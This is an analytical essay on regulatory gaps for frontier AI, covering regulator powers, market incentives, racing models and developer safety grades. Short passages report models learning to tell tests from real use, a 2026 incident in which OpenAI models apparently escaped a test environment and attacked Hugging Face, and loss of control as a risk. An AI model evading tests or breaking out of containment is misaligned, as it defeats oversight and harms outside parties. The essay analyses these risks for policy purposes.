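# Regulatory gaps for frontier AI: what markets and existing regulators cover, and what governments could add

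## What is a regulatory gap, and how would we know that one exists?

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, writing software and operating a computer, whereas earlier AI systems mostly did one job each. A handful of companies build frontier models, and many other organisations put them into products. Governments have to decide how much of this activity needs its own rules. Some people think that companies' concern for profit and reputation, together with existing regulators of banks, medicines and aircraft, will control the risks. Others think that this combination leaves some serious risks unaddressed.

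A regulatory gap is a serious risk that remains unacceptably high despite private incentives and any public bodies with the mandate, powers and capacity to act on it. A country can lack an AI statute without having such a gap. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd, a British technology minister, told Parliament that "AI is already regulated in the UK" because each regulator deals with AI in its own field (Bird & Bird, *AI regulation in the UK*). By contrast, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, describe the United States as relying on laws written for other purposes and lacking a coherent regime run by a body with deep technical and legal capacity. Whether either country has a gap depends on which risk is at issue, who could reduce it, and whether anyone can make them do so, rather than on how many laws it has.

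### From developer to user

Which models count as frontier changes over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, all of which newer models have since overtaken. A legislature cannot simply write "the best models" into a statute, because a company must know in advance whether the rules apply to it. Capabilities can also appear unexpectedly during training, so they are a poor trigger for duties that begin before training.

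The usual answer is a compute threshold, a set amount of calculation used to train the model. The EU AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry "systemic risk"; President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a threshold ten times higher. Schuett and colleagues point out that compute is only a proxy for capability, and capability only a proxy for risk, so they treat the threshold as a first filter, to be followed by a proper risk assessment. Compute has probably become a weaker proxy since they wrote. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research up to December 2025, found that recent gains in capability came increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation when the model is used.

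Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant for its customers. Another company, the developer, first trains the model. It gathers and cleans a vast body of data, trains a base model over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and then refines it with further training and feedback. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. To turn the model into a usable system, someone must add components such as an interface, filters and access to tools. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built around the model GPT-5.

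Internal deployment is when the developer uses the model within its own company, whether before releasing it or without ever releasing it. If the developer releases the model, it can keep the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on its own servers and sell access, or publish them for anyone to download. The bank in this example buys access and builds its assistant on the model. This makes the bank a deployer, a company or public body that uses a model in its own product or service. The customer who asks about a mortgage is the user.

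Rules can apply at three stages of this chain: development, release and use. At development, the law might require a developer to secure its weights against theft, test for dangerous capabilities, or control what its staff do with an unreleased model. At release, it might set conditions for giving outsiders access, or require a licence, which is permission obtained beforehand. At use, the law governs how the bank may use AI in its dealings with borrowers, whoever built the model. Lawyers call this use-based regulation. Entity-based regulation applies to a company because of its size or activity and covers its conduct as a whole, so it can span both development and release.

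The point at which a rule applies determines what it misses. A duty triggered by a model's release does not cover internal deployment, and a duty on a bank that uses the model does not cover the developer, even when the fault lies in the model.

### The risks in question

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using a model to cause harm. Cyberattacks are the best-documented serious case. In one competition, an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal with little supervision, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal and state-linked groups already use such tools. When the report appeared, it was still uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In the bank example, the misuser could be a person with no connection to the bank who buys access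 to the same model and attacks someone else.

Malfunctions happen when the system itself goes wrong without anyone intending harm. The bank's assistant might invent a loan condition, for example. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for this, though they were improving in relevant respects. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* refers to a "loss-of-control incident" at OpenAI the following year that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cato uses the phrase more loosely than Bengio and colleagues do, but the incident is still relevant here because it harmed an outside company with no deployer or customer in between.

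Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI across the economy and can arise without any single company making a bad decision. In early evidence on jobs, for example, Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. The EU AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A model's capacity to help with cyberattacks could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act and a misuse risk in the report's scheme.

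### What a regulator needs in order to act

A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one industry or product type. Sector regulators work well enough for some kinds of AI. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, gives the example of self-driving cars. The outsiders they mainly endanger are other road users, and road-safety agencies already exist to deal with that danger. The chapter calls this match between an institution and its problem "institutional fit", and contrasts it with frontier AI, whose harms affect national security, the economy and democratic life at once.

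To reduce a risk, a regulator needs five things, any of which can be missing: a mandate that covers the risk, authority over the company that can fix it, a suitable power, enough expertise and information to use that power well, and enough time to act.

If no regulator has a mandate to address a risk, nobody is responsible for it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), a briefing on the British plan to rely on existing regulators, found that nobody comprehensively monitors recruitment and employment, even inside regulated industries, and that parts of the private sector, such as retail, have no regulator of their own. A mandate can also cover only part of a problem. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that the US Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 restricted federal agencies' access to bank records but not what the banks did with them. Several bodies may also each be responsible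 for part of a problem while none is responsible for the whole, which CeSIA calls a coordination gap. Still, general law sometimes covers a risk that no regulator was assigned. When the internet became commercial in the 1990s and the United States had no general privacy statute, the Federal Trade Commission began policing data abuses under its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices.

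A regulator may have a mandate but lack power over the company best able to fix a problem. The bank's supervisor can order the bank to withdraw its assistant, but the bank cannot retrain the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that regulators may struggle to reach the upstream companies best able to address a harm, which leaves responsibility with the organisation using the tool. Regulators face a similar problem when the developer is in another country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers states outside the frontier of model development, which have to write rules for models that foreign companies train. It cites one analyst, Leicht, who concludes that governing deployment is the tractable task for such states. That is sensible advice, but it leaves the regulation of development to foreign governments.

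A regulator may have the wrong kind of power. Authority to fine a company after an accident is little use against a danger that has to be caught in testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute reported that British regulators' powers vary greatly and that many regulators are equipped to examine technology only at the point of use or sale. It singled out the lack of powers to hold developers and sellers of AI tools to safety requirements.

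A regulator may have adequate legal power but lack the expertise or information to use it. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators know less about frontier models than developers do and have limited access to the information they would need to learn more. Outsiders know especially little about systems that developers deploy internally. Test results do not fully solve this problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected until after release.

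Finally, regulators may act too late. Rule-making is slow compared with model development, and some steps cannot be undone. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall them, so an order that would have prevented a harm before release may achieve nothing afterward.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A missing mandate or power usually calls for legislation. Missing expertise may call only for money and staff, and if a government creates a new agency instead, both the new agency and the existing regulator could lack that expertise.

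### Why thin coverage is not proof

One could try to find gaps by measurement. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares 684 federal documents on AI, dated January 2020 to January 2026, with a survey of 272 experts. It records which of 14 sectors and 24 risks each document addressed and in how much detail. The experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. The paper's simplest score rescales this rating to run from 0 to 1, then subtracts the share of documents on the risk that also mention the sector. A positive score means the documents give the risk in that sector less attention than the rating would suggest. For example, if experts rate a sector 4 for some risk, which rescales to 0.75, and 30% of the documents on that risk mention the sector, the score is 0.45.

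Experts rated finance and healthcare as highly vulnerable, but the documents covered them thinly compared with public administration and national security. Risks from interactions between AI agents hardly appeared. These are useful places to look for gaps, but as Hung and colleagues say, the scores cannot show that a gap exists. The collection includes proposals that never became law and mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without being about it. Finance and healthcare both have extensive regulation of that sort. Most scores are also positive by construction, since experts rated nearly everything as at least moderately vulnerable and few documents mention every sector. The scores therefore rank sectors against one another without measuring how much protection anyone has.

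### Four conditions for a real gap

A stricter test asks about one risk at a time. The gap is real if all of the following hold.

1. The risk is serious, taking its likelihood and its severity together.
2. Private incentives leave it higher than the public should accept.
3. No existing public body can bring it down to an acceptable level.
4. A government measure would do better, counting its costs, than leaving the matter alone.

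American regulators already use a similar approach. In its guidelines for economic analyses (EPA, 2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency tells officials to explain why the market and other public and private institutions have failed to correct a problem, and to list existing federal, state and local activity that addresses it.

The first condition should probably require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, publishes a checklist for judging official analyses whose first question is whether the agency has used empirical evidence to define a significant, systemic problem. That is a fair requirement for food poisoning or road accidents, but applied strictly to loss of control over AI, it would rule out action until after the event. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that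 act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. If the standard of evidence varied with the burden of the measure, laboratory results and reasoned extrapolation could justify a duty to report incidents but not a ban on training.

The second condition concerns market failure. A common form is the externality, a cost that falls on people who are not party to an activity and that its producer does not pay. Meeting this condition, or even the third, does not show that government must step in, because the available remedy may not be an improvement. Executive Order 12866, which EPA (2010) quotes in an earlier edition of its guidelines, names "material failures of private markets" among the compelling needs that can justify a regulation. But the White House budget office, in a set of answers on how to apply its own rules,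 told agencies to judge a regulation by its net benefits, meaning the benefits minus the costs.

Governments can also fail. Detailed rules can go out of date and turn into box-ticking, as Schuett and colleagues warn, while broad principles are harder to enforce and leave developers unsure what the law requires. Officials can also have too much discretion. The Cato Institute complains that in 2026 the US administration put export controls on a leading developer with little or no justification. It adds that there is no clear threshold for when a company has broken its commitments, and that a future administration could use this discretion against a company whose models it finds politically distasteful. Cato is a libertarian organization and generally wary of regulation, but its objection does not depend on its politics, because a power whose use nobody can predict or review may do more harm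 than the risk it was meant to control.

Doing nothing also has drawbacks, which belong in the same comparison. Sometimes the comparison should include a slower measure as well. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that any single recent measure may be better than none, but argue that each hasty patch adds to a "regulatory debt" that makes the next law harder to build. A measure could therefore meet the fourth condition this year and still be worse than a slower one. If a risk meets the first three conditions but no proposed measure meets the fourth, the problem remains, and it makes sense to spend public money on finding a measure that would work.

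## How far does profit give developers a reason to make their systems safe?

If a bank's AI assistant invents loan conditions, the bank loses customers and may switch to another developer's model. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to find the fault first, even if no regulator requires it. For failures of this kind, markets have some advantages over regulators. The bank understands its own business, sees errors daily and can change supplier within months, while a regulator may need years to write a rule.

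Developers also have a reputation to protect beyond any single contract, because a developer whose model embarrasses one well-known client will find it harder to win the next. Safety work can also bring in money directly. A model that follows instructions and stays within the permissions its user has given it is more useful and does less damage, so a developer that wants to sell AI agents to companies has to do some safety research to have a product.

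Profit gives developers a reason to prevent a harm only if customers notice it, care about it and know whose product caused it. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a model invents a loan condition, the bank using it can trace the error within a day. But if a stranger uses the same model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital, which was not the developer's customer, may never learn which model the attacker used.

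### Why private safety spending can fall short

The hospital's loss is an externality, so the developer would be paying for a precaution that protects somebody else. Bengio and colleagues give the example of intimate images made with AI without the consent of the person shown, who suffers the psychological and social harm. Bad publicity hurts the developer too, but probably much less than the images hurt the victims.

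Buyers can also increase one another's risk. A few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect all three sectors at once. A bank that picks the most popular model has no reason to consider the risk its choice adds to the rest of the financial system.

A different problem is that rivals can copy safety research. If one developer pays for a method of detecting when a model behaves differently under test, others can read the paper or hire the researcher and get the benefit without the expense. Economists call this kind of knowledge a public good, and private companies tend to produce too little of it. The difficulty is mostly in funding the work, because once the method exists, its inventor loses little by sharing it and may gain if a rival's accident would hurt the whole industry. Findings that make a model more capable are worth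 more to a company that keeps them secret, so funding tends to go to those.

Many buyers also cannot judge safety. The bank can test whether its assistant quotes the right rate, but it cannot easily find out how well the developer protects its weights or whether the model would help a criminal. Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, according to Bengio and colleagues, and no standardised external audits check whether they follow their own safety policies. Buyers who cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will not pay extra for care, so careful developers cannot recover what they spend on it. A trustworthy label would help buyers tell the difference, but it would not address externalities, since a well-informed bank would still pay for its own protection and not the hospital's.

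Developers also share a reputation. After a serious accident at one of them, customers and legislators may distrust them all, so part of the punishment falls on careful companies instead of the careless one. This gives companies a reason to police each other. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' views, quotes one expert who suggested that developers could jointly own an insurer and use it to set minimum standards and collaborate on safety research. Such a group would need to see what its members are doing and be able to punish them, but developers keep much of that information from one another.

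Finally, developers are racing one another, so a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI risks, describes the outcome as a collective action problem in which every company spends less on safety than it would prefer, but none gains an advantage because all have cut back. Another expert in the study of 272 specialists predicted that market pressure would make firms release models even when they understood internally that outsized harms were probable. This prediction doesn't show how developers have behaved so far.

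### The arithmetic of one precaution

The following numbers are illustrative. A precaution costs a developer $1 billion and reduces the chance of a $500 billion loss by one percentage point. On average it saves society 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion, so it is well worth buying. But suppose the developer would bear only 10% of the loss, with the rest falling on outsiders. Its own expected saving is then $0.5 billion, half of what the precaution costs. A company that cares only about profit will buy a precaution if

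share of the loss it bears × fall in probability × size of the loss > cost.

The break-even share is the precaution's cost divided by its value to society. Here that is $1 billion divided by $5 billion, so the developer would have to bear at least 20% of the loss.

If the precaution also delays the model's release and the developer loses $2 billion of profit to a rival, the developer's private cost rises to $3 billion and the break-even share to 60%. Society's cost also rises if customers go without something valuable during the delay, but if the rival serves them equally well, the $2 billion merely moves from one company to another. Even if the full $2 billion counted as a cost to society, society would pay $3 billion for a benefit of $5 billion.

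Customers can make up the shortfall when they value the precaution and can verify it. To break even, the developer needs only another $0.5 billion of revenue without the delay, but $2.5 billion with it.

Agreement among companies also helps, but it can still leave out precautions that would benefit the public more than they cost. Suppose there are three developers, and a disaster at any of them would cost each one 10% of the $500 billion. Together they bear 30% of the loss, so the precaution is worth $1.5 billion to them as a group, and they would gain by sharing its $1 billion cost. If it cost $2 billion, they would refuse, although it would still be worth $5 billion to society.

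Someone could estimate these quantities for a bank's chatbot from complaints and sales. Nobody can calculate the fall in the probability of a catastrophe this way, because there is no record of how often one happens. The developer's share of the loss is also capped, because shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. Once the company is bankrupt, a larger disaster costs them nothing extra. Liability and insurance can raise the developer's share, within limits that depend on the law.

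### Everyday errors in a supply chain

The example assumes that the developer deals directly with the public, but developers usually reach the public through deployers, which have their own incentives. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

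The developer first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each deployer over a fee. Each deployer then adds safety training with its own data, and the deployers compete for customers. Accidents cost a deployer money through lost reputation or fines. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. A deployer's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data and a, b and β are constants. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the accident cost, b/n^β.

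Tsoy finds that deployers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents lower a deployer's costs, which helps it take sales from rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from that transfer. When Tsoy adds consumers' benefit from the products to industry profit, deployers overspend only if there are enough of them and their products are similar enough. With five deployers, they overspend only if the products score above about 0.59 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Even this broader measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

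The developer may spend too little on safety because it has to bargain with deployers for its reward. Suppose it captures half of every dollar that its safety training saves them. It will stop when spending another dollar would save them less than two dollars, although the industry would still benefit from more training. If the deployers also train on their own data, and the usefulness of the developer's data to them grows with the square root of its quantity, Tsoy's formulas imply that the developer buys about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit. The deployers would gain by jointly paying for more data, but each bargains alone, so they don't.

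This matters for frontier AI because the developer's work protects every deployer at once. A developer that supplies more deployers invests more, since it can charge all of them for the same improvement. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, and the model has only one developer, so it does not cover a race between frontier developers. The model also assumes that accidents are expensive for deployers, so it is not evidence that the market punishes accidents. Its results also depend on the shape of the cost curve, which Tsoy takes from general results on how models improve with data, not from records of real accidents. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which used a different curve and did not directly account for competition between deployers, a weak safety rule could reduce safety spending, which does not happen in Tsoy's model.

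### Races in which only the winner is paid

Most formal work on catastrophic risk builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), for example, models several firms competing to build a transformative AI system. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a firm down, so each is tempted to cut safety a little to improve its odds of winning. Its rivals then have the same temptation, and safety falls at every firm.

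How far safety falls depends on enmity, which in the game measures how much a firm minds losing to someone else. At 0, a firm values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, and at 1 it considers that victory as bad as disaster. If three firms have equal chances of winning and an expected safety of 0.9, then with enmity at 0 each expects a payoff of 0.9 whoever wins, and gains nothing by cutting corners. With enmity at 1, each expects only 0.3 because a rival's win is worth nothing to it, and cutting corners is much more tempting. Enmity is presumably high between companies that publicly distrust each other, but the modeller chooses its value.

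*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above human level. The firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, AGI arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to be catastrophic.

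Once the number of firms passes a certain threshold, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that quits gives up its chance of winning but is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by its rivals. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, this would explain why executives warn of the danger while investing billions in the technology. It would also explain why a company might want regulation for selfish reasons, since a rule that slows every firm relieves the pressure on each.

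The same cutoff complicates an obvious remedy, restricting computing power. In this model, extra resources always bring AGI forward, but whether they raise or lower the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the cutoff. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety because each firm can put more into safety as well as development. A limit on computing power could then delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives.

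Having fewer developers might make AI safer by removing some competitive pressure. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) adds that a small number of developers would be easier to monitor. It also warns that large technology companies have invested in developers that say they put safety first, and that these investors may dilute that priority. Concentration therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining companies will prioritize safety. It also leaves customers with less choice, which weakens the market pressure on developers to fix faults that customers can see.

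### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

A developer may hurry because it wants its profit sooner, because others would bear most of the harm, or because it wants to beat its rivals. These motives call for different remedies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separates them using a model of three labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab puts all three out of business.

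Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe before a lab accepts it. Gan measures this in cumulative hazard, the monthly risk added up over time. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which corresponds to an 11% chance of catastrophe. A rule that bound all the labs and maximised their joint payoff would keep slowing them until another month cut cumulative hazard by only 0.0025. This matches the monthly discount rate of 0.25%, the ordinary cost of receiving money a month later.

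A lab that chooses for itself counts only a third of the hazard it adds, since the other labs bear the rest. The month must therefore buy three times as much safety, or 0.75%, before the lab accepts it. The lab also wants to win a commercial prize. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, which adds another 7.5 percentage points. With N labs the full hurdle is

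N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3%, or 33 times the one under a common rule.

| Arrangement in Gan's baseline | Hazard cut required for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
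|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Separate choices, with no prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

In Gan's model, the racing labs finish the takeoff period in 18 months, while the common rule stretches it to 69. Removing the prize for speed first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between the two cases. If Gan first makes each lab count all its own hazard, removing the prize afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average over the two orders is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other, as a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds far more strongly to any reward for speed.

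Nobody has measured the quantities that produce these results. The 75% risk and the 18 months are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then sets the strength of the contest to make that choice optimal. The contest's share of the gap is therefore whatever the other two forces cannot explain. If the starting risk is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger cause. If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, no strength of contest can produce the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates are 5 to 10%, but replies, reasonably, that a forecast which assumes a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one that does not.

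Gan's assumption about safety research matters even more. In the baseline, safety knowledge grows steadily with time and makes each later AI system less dangerous, so waiting is valuable. If Gan removes this learning, delay only prolongs exposure to a dangerous technology, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule. Using Gan's model to argue for a slowdown therefore requires evidence that the extra months would produce useful safety research.

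The model also gives a reason to doubt remedies that don't limit speed. If every lab devotes 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to about 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, would not slow the race.

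Restraint by a single lab brings only part of the safety gain of a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their capability share from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the gain that the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about credible unilateral commitments and expect competitors to respond by slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals may either slow down or speed up in response to a small act of restraint. With three labs, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each surviving lab keeps regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. The baseline is exactly on that boundary, and nobody knows the size of the prize.

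Copying discourages developers from funding safety research, but it would also remove their reason to race for capability. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When companies would slow down by themselves

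In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. In the models so far, firms mostly choose only once. Real developers watch and react to each other, which can sustain restraint or destroy it.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall as its rival's capability rises. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety research does.

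Whether the firms pace themselves depends on how the hazard compares with the profit from speed. If both firms gain more profit from racing together than they lose to the hazard, pacing forever is not an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing its plan). If the hazard is high enough that a firm would rather slow down even against a rival that always races, racing forever is not an equilibrium. Between these two cases, either outcome is possible, and the result depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

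The two cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, between the two cutoffs, two level firms each earn about 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race (per unit of initial profit, with a discount rate of 3), so both would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead earns only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, so it races too. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing becomes attractive at a much smaller hazard.

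This is the best theoretical case that profit alone could restrain developers. But "low" hazard means low compared with the companies' profits, and the basic model gives no weight to what anyone else would lose. A risk that most people would consider intolerable could therefore count as low, and the two firms would race despite knowing the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about wider losses would find pacing easier to sustain. Nobody has estimated the hazard or the two profit rates for real developers, so we cannot use the model to determine which of the three cases the industry is in.

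Secrecy makes restraint harder. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals see their progress only after a lag. In the model, a firm that abandons restraint can race for the whole lag before its rival finds out. If the safe pace is half of top speed and the lag is six months, the firm that races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which retaliation cannot take away. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can therefore sustain restraint only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it by reporting on unreleased models. Such reporting would make restraint possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every lag they consider.

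*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart, and it reaches a more hopeful result for firms that can see each other perfectly. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice, so both stop by the time the risk of going further exceeds the proportional gain in profit. For example, if another month would raise all future profits by 2%, they continue when the chance of ending those profits is 1% but stop when it is 3%. This result differs from that of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* partly because the papers make different assumptions. In *Racing to Ruin*, only building more advanced technology is dangerous, and a firm that stops can safely keep using what it has, whereas in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* an AI model that is ahead of safety research remains dangerous during a pause.

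The hopeful result weakens when firms learn of each other's decisions only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. With little trust, both race to disaster. With an intermediate amount, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because it makes waiting less risky and each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes faster still.

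## What have developers done when safety was costly?

The models of racing developers predict that a company will skimp on a precaution when outsiders get most of the benefit and rivals will not wait. These predictions depend on assumed motives, so they need checking against what developers do. Two studies have scored many companies on their safety practices, and in 2026 several developers had to choose publicly between safety and speed.

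### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect unreleased weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Nobody could penalise a company for breaking a promise, and the White House did not set up a system to check whether companies kept their promises.

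*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using only material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI met 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%, while Apple met 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway. There are no scores from before the commitments to compare them with.

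Companies scored highest, 92% on average, on watermarking AI-made audio and images or otherwise recording their origin, but many passed only because they make no models that generate audio or images. The eight that do still averaged 84%, although much of the benefit goes to outsiders. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. But the average score was 34% on rewards for reporting flaws and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. These results only partly fit the theory. The low score on weights is weak evidence of neglect, because weights are among a developer's most valuable property, which gives it a commercial reason to guard them and a good reason to keep its defences secret. Some of the signatories also hardly develop models at all.

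A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove a broken promise. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof. Some of the scoring was also generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The yes-or-no scores also don't show whether a company gave up any revenue or time to earn a point.

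### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. Its summer 2026 edition grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts selected by the institute then graded the companies, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed.

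| Developer | Overall grade (score) | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

On this scale, an A would be 4.0. "Safety frameworks" are the policies in which companies say how they will identify and control serious risks. "Existential safety" covers their strategy, monitoring and research for keeping far more capable AI under control. Existential safety has the lowest grades, and it is also the area where the largest share of the benefits goes to people outside the companies.

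The institute could not verify what companies told it, and it had trouble distinguishing poor practice from poor disclosure. Some indicators also partly measure agreement with the institute's outlook, such as whether a company answered the questionnaire and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). One reviewer leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Someone who thinks the institute exaggerates the danger could reasonably discount part of a low grade.

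Its findings about written policies are easier to check. The reviewers found that xAI's policy sets risk thresholds but has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for revenue, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

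### Costs that developers accepted in 2026

The institute stopped collecting evidence just before the most expensive safety decisions on public record. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI also found early signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

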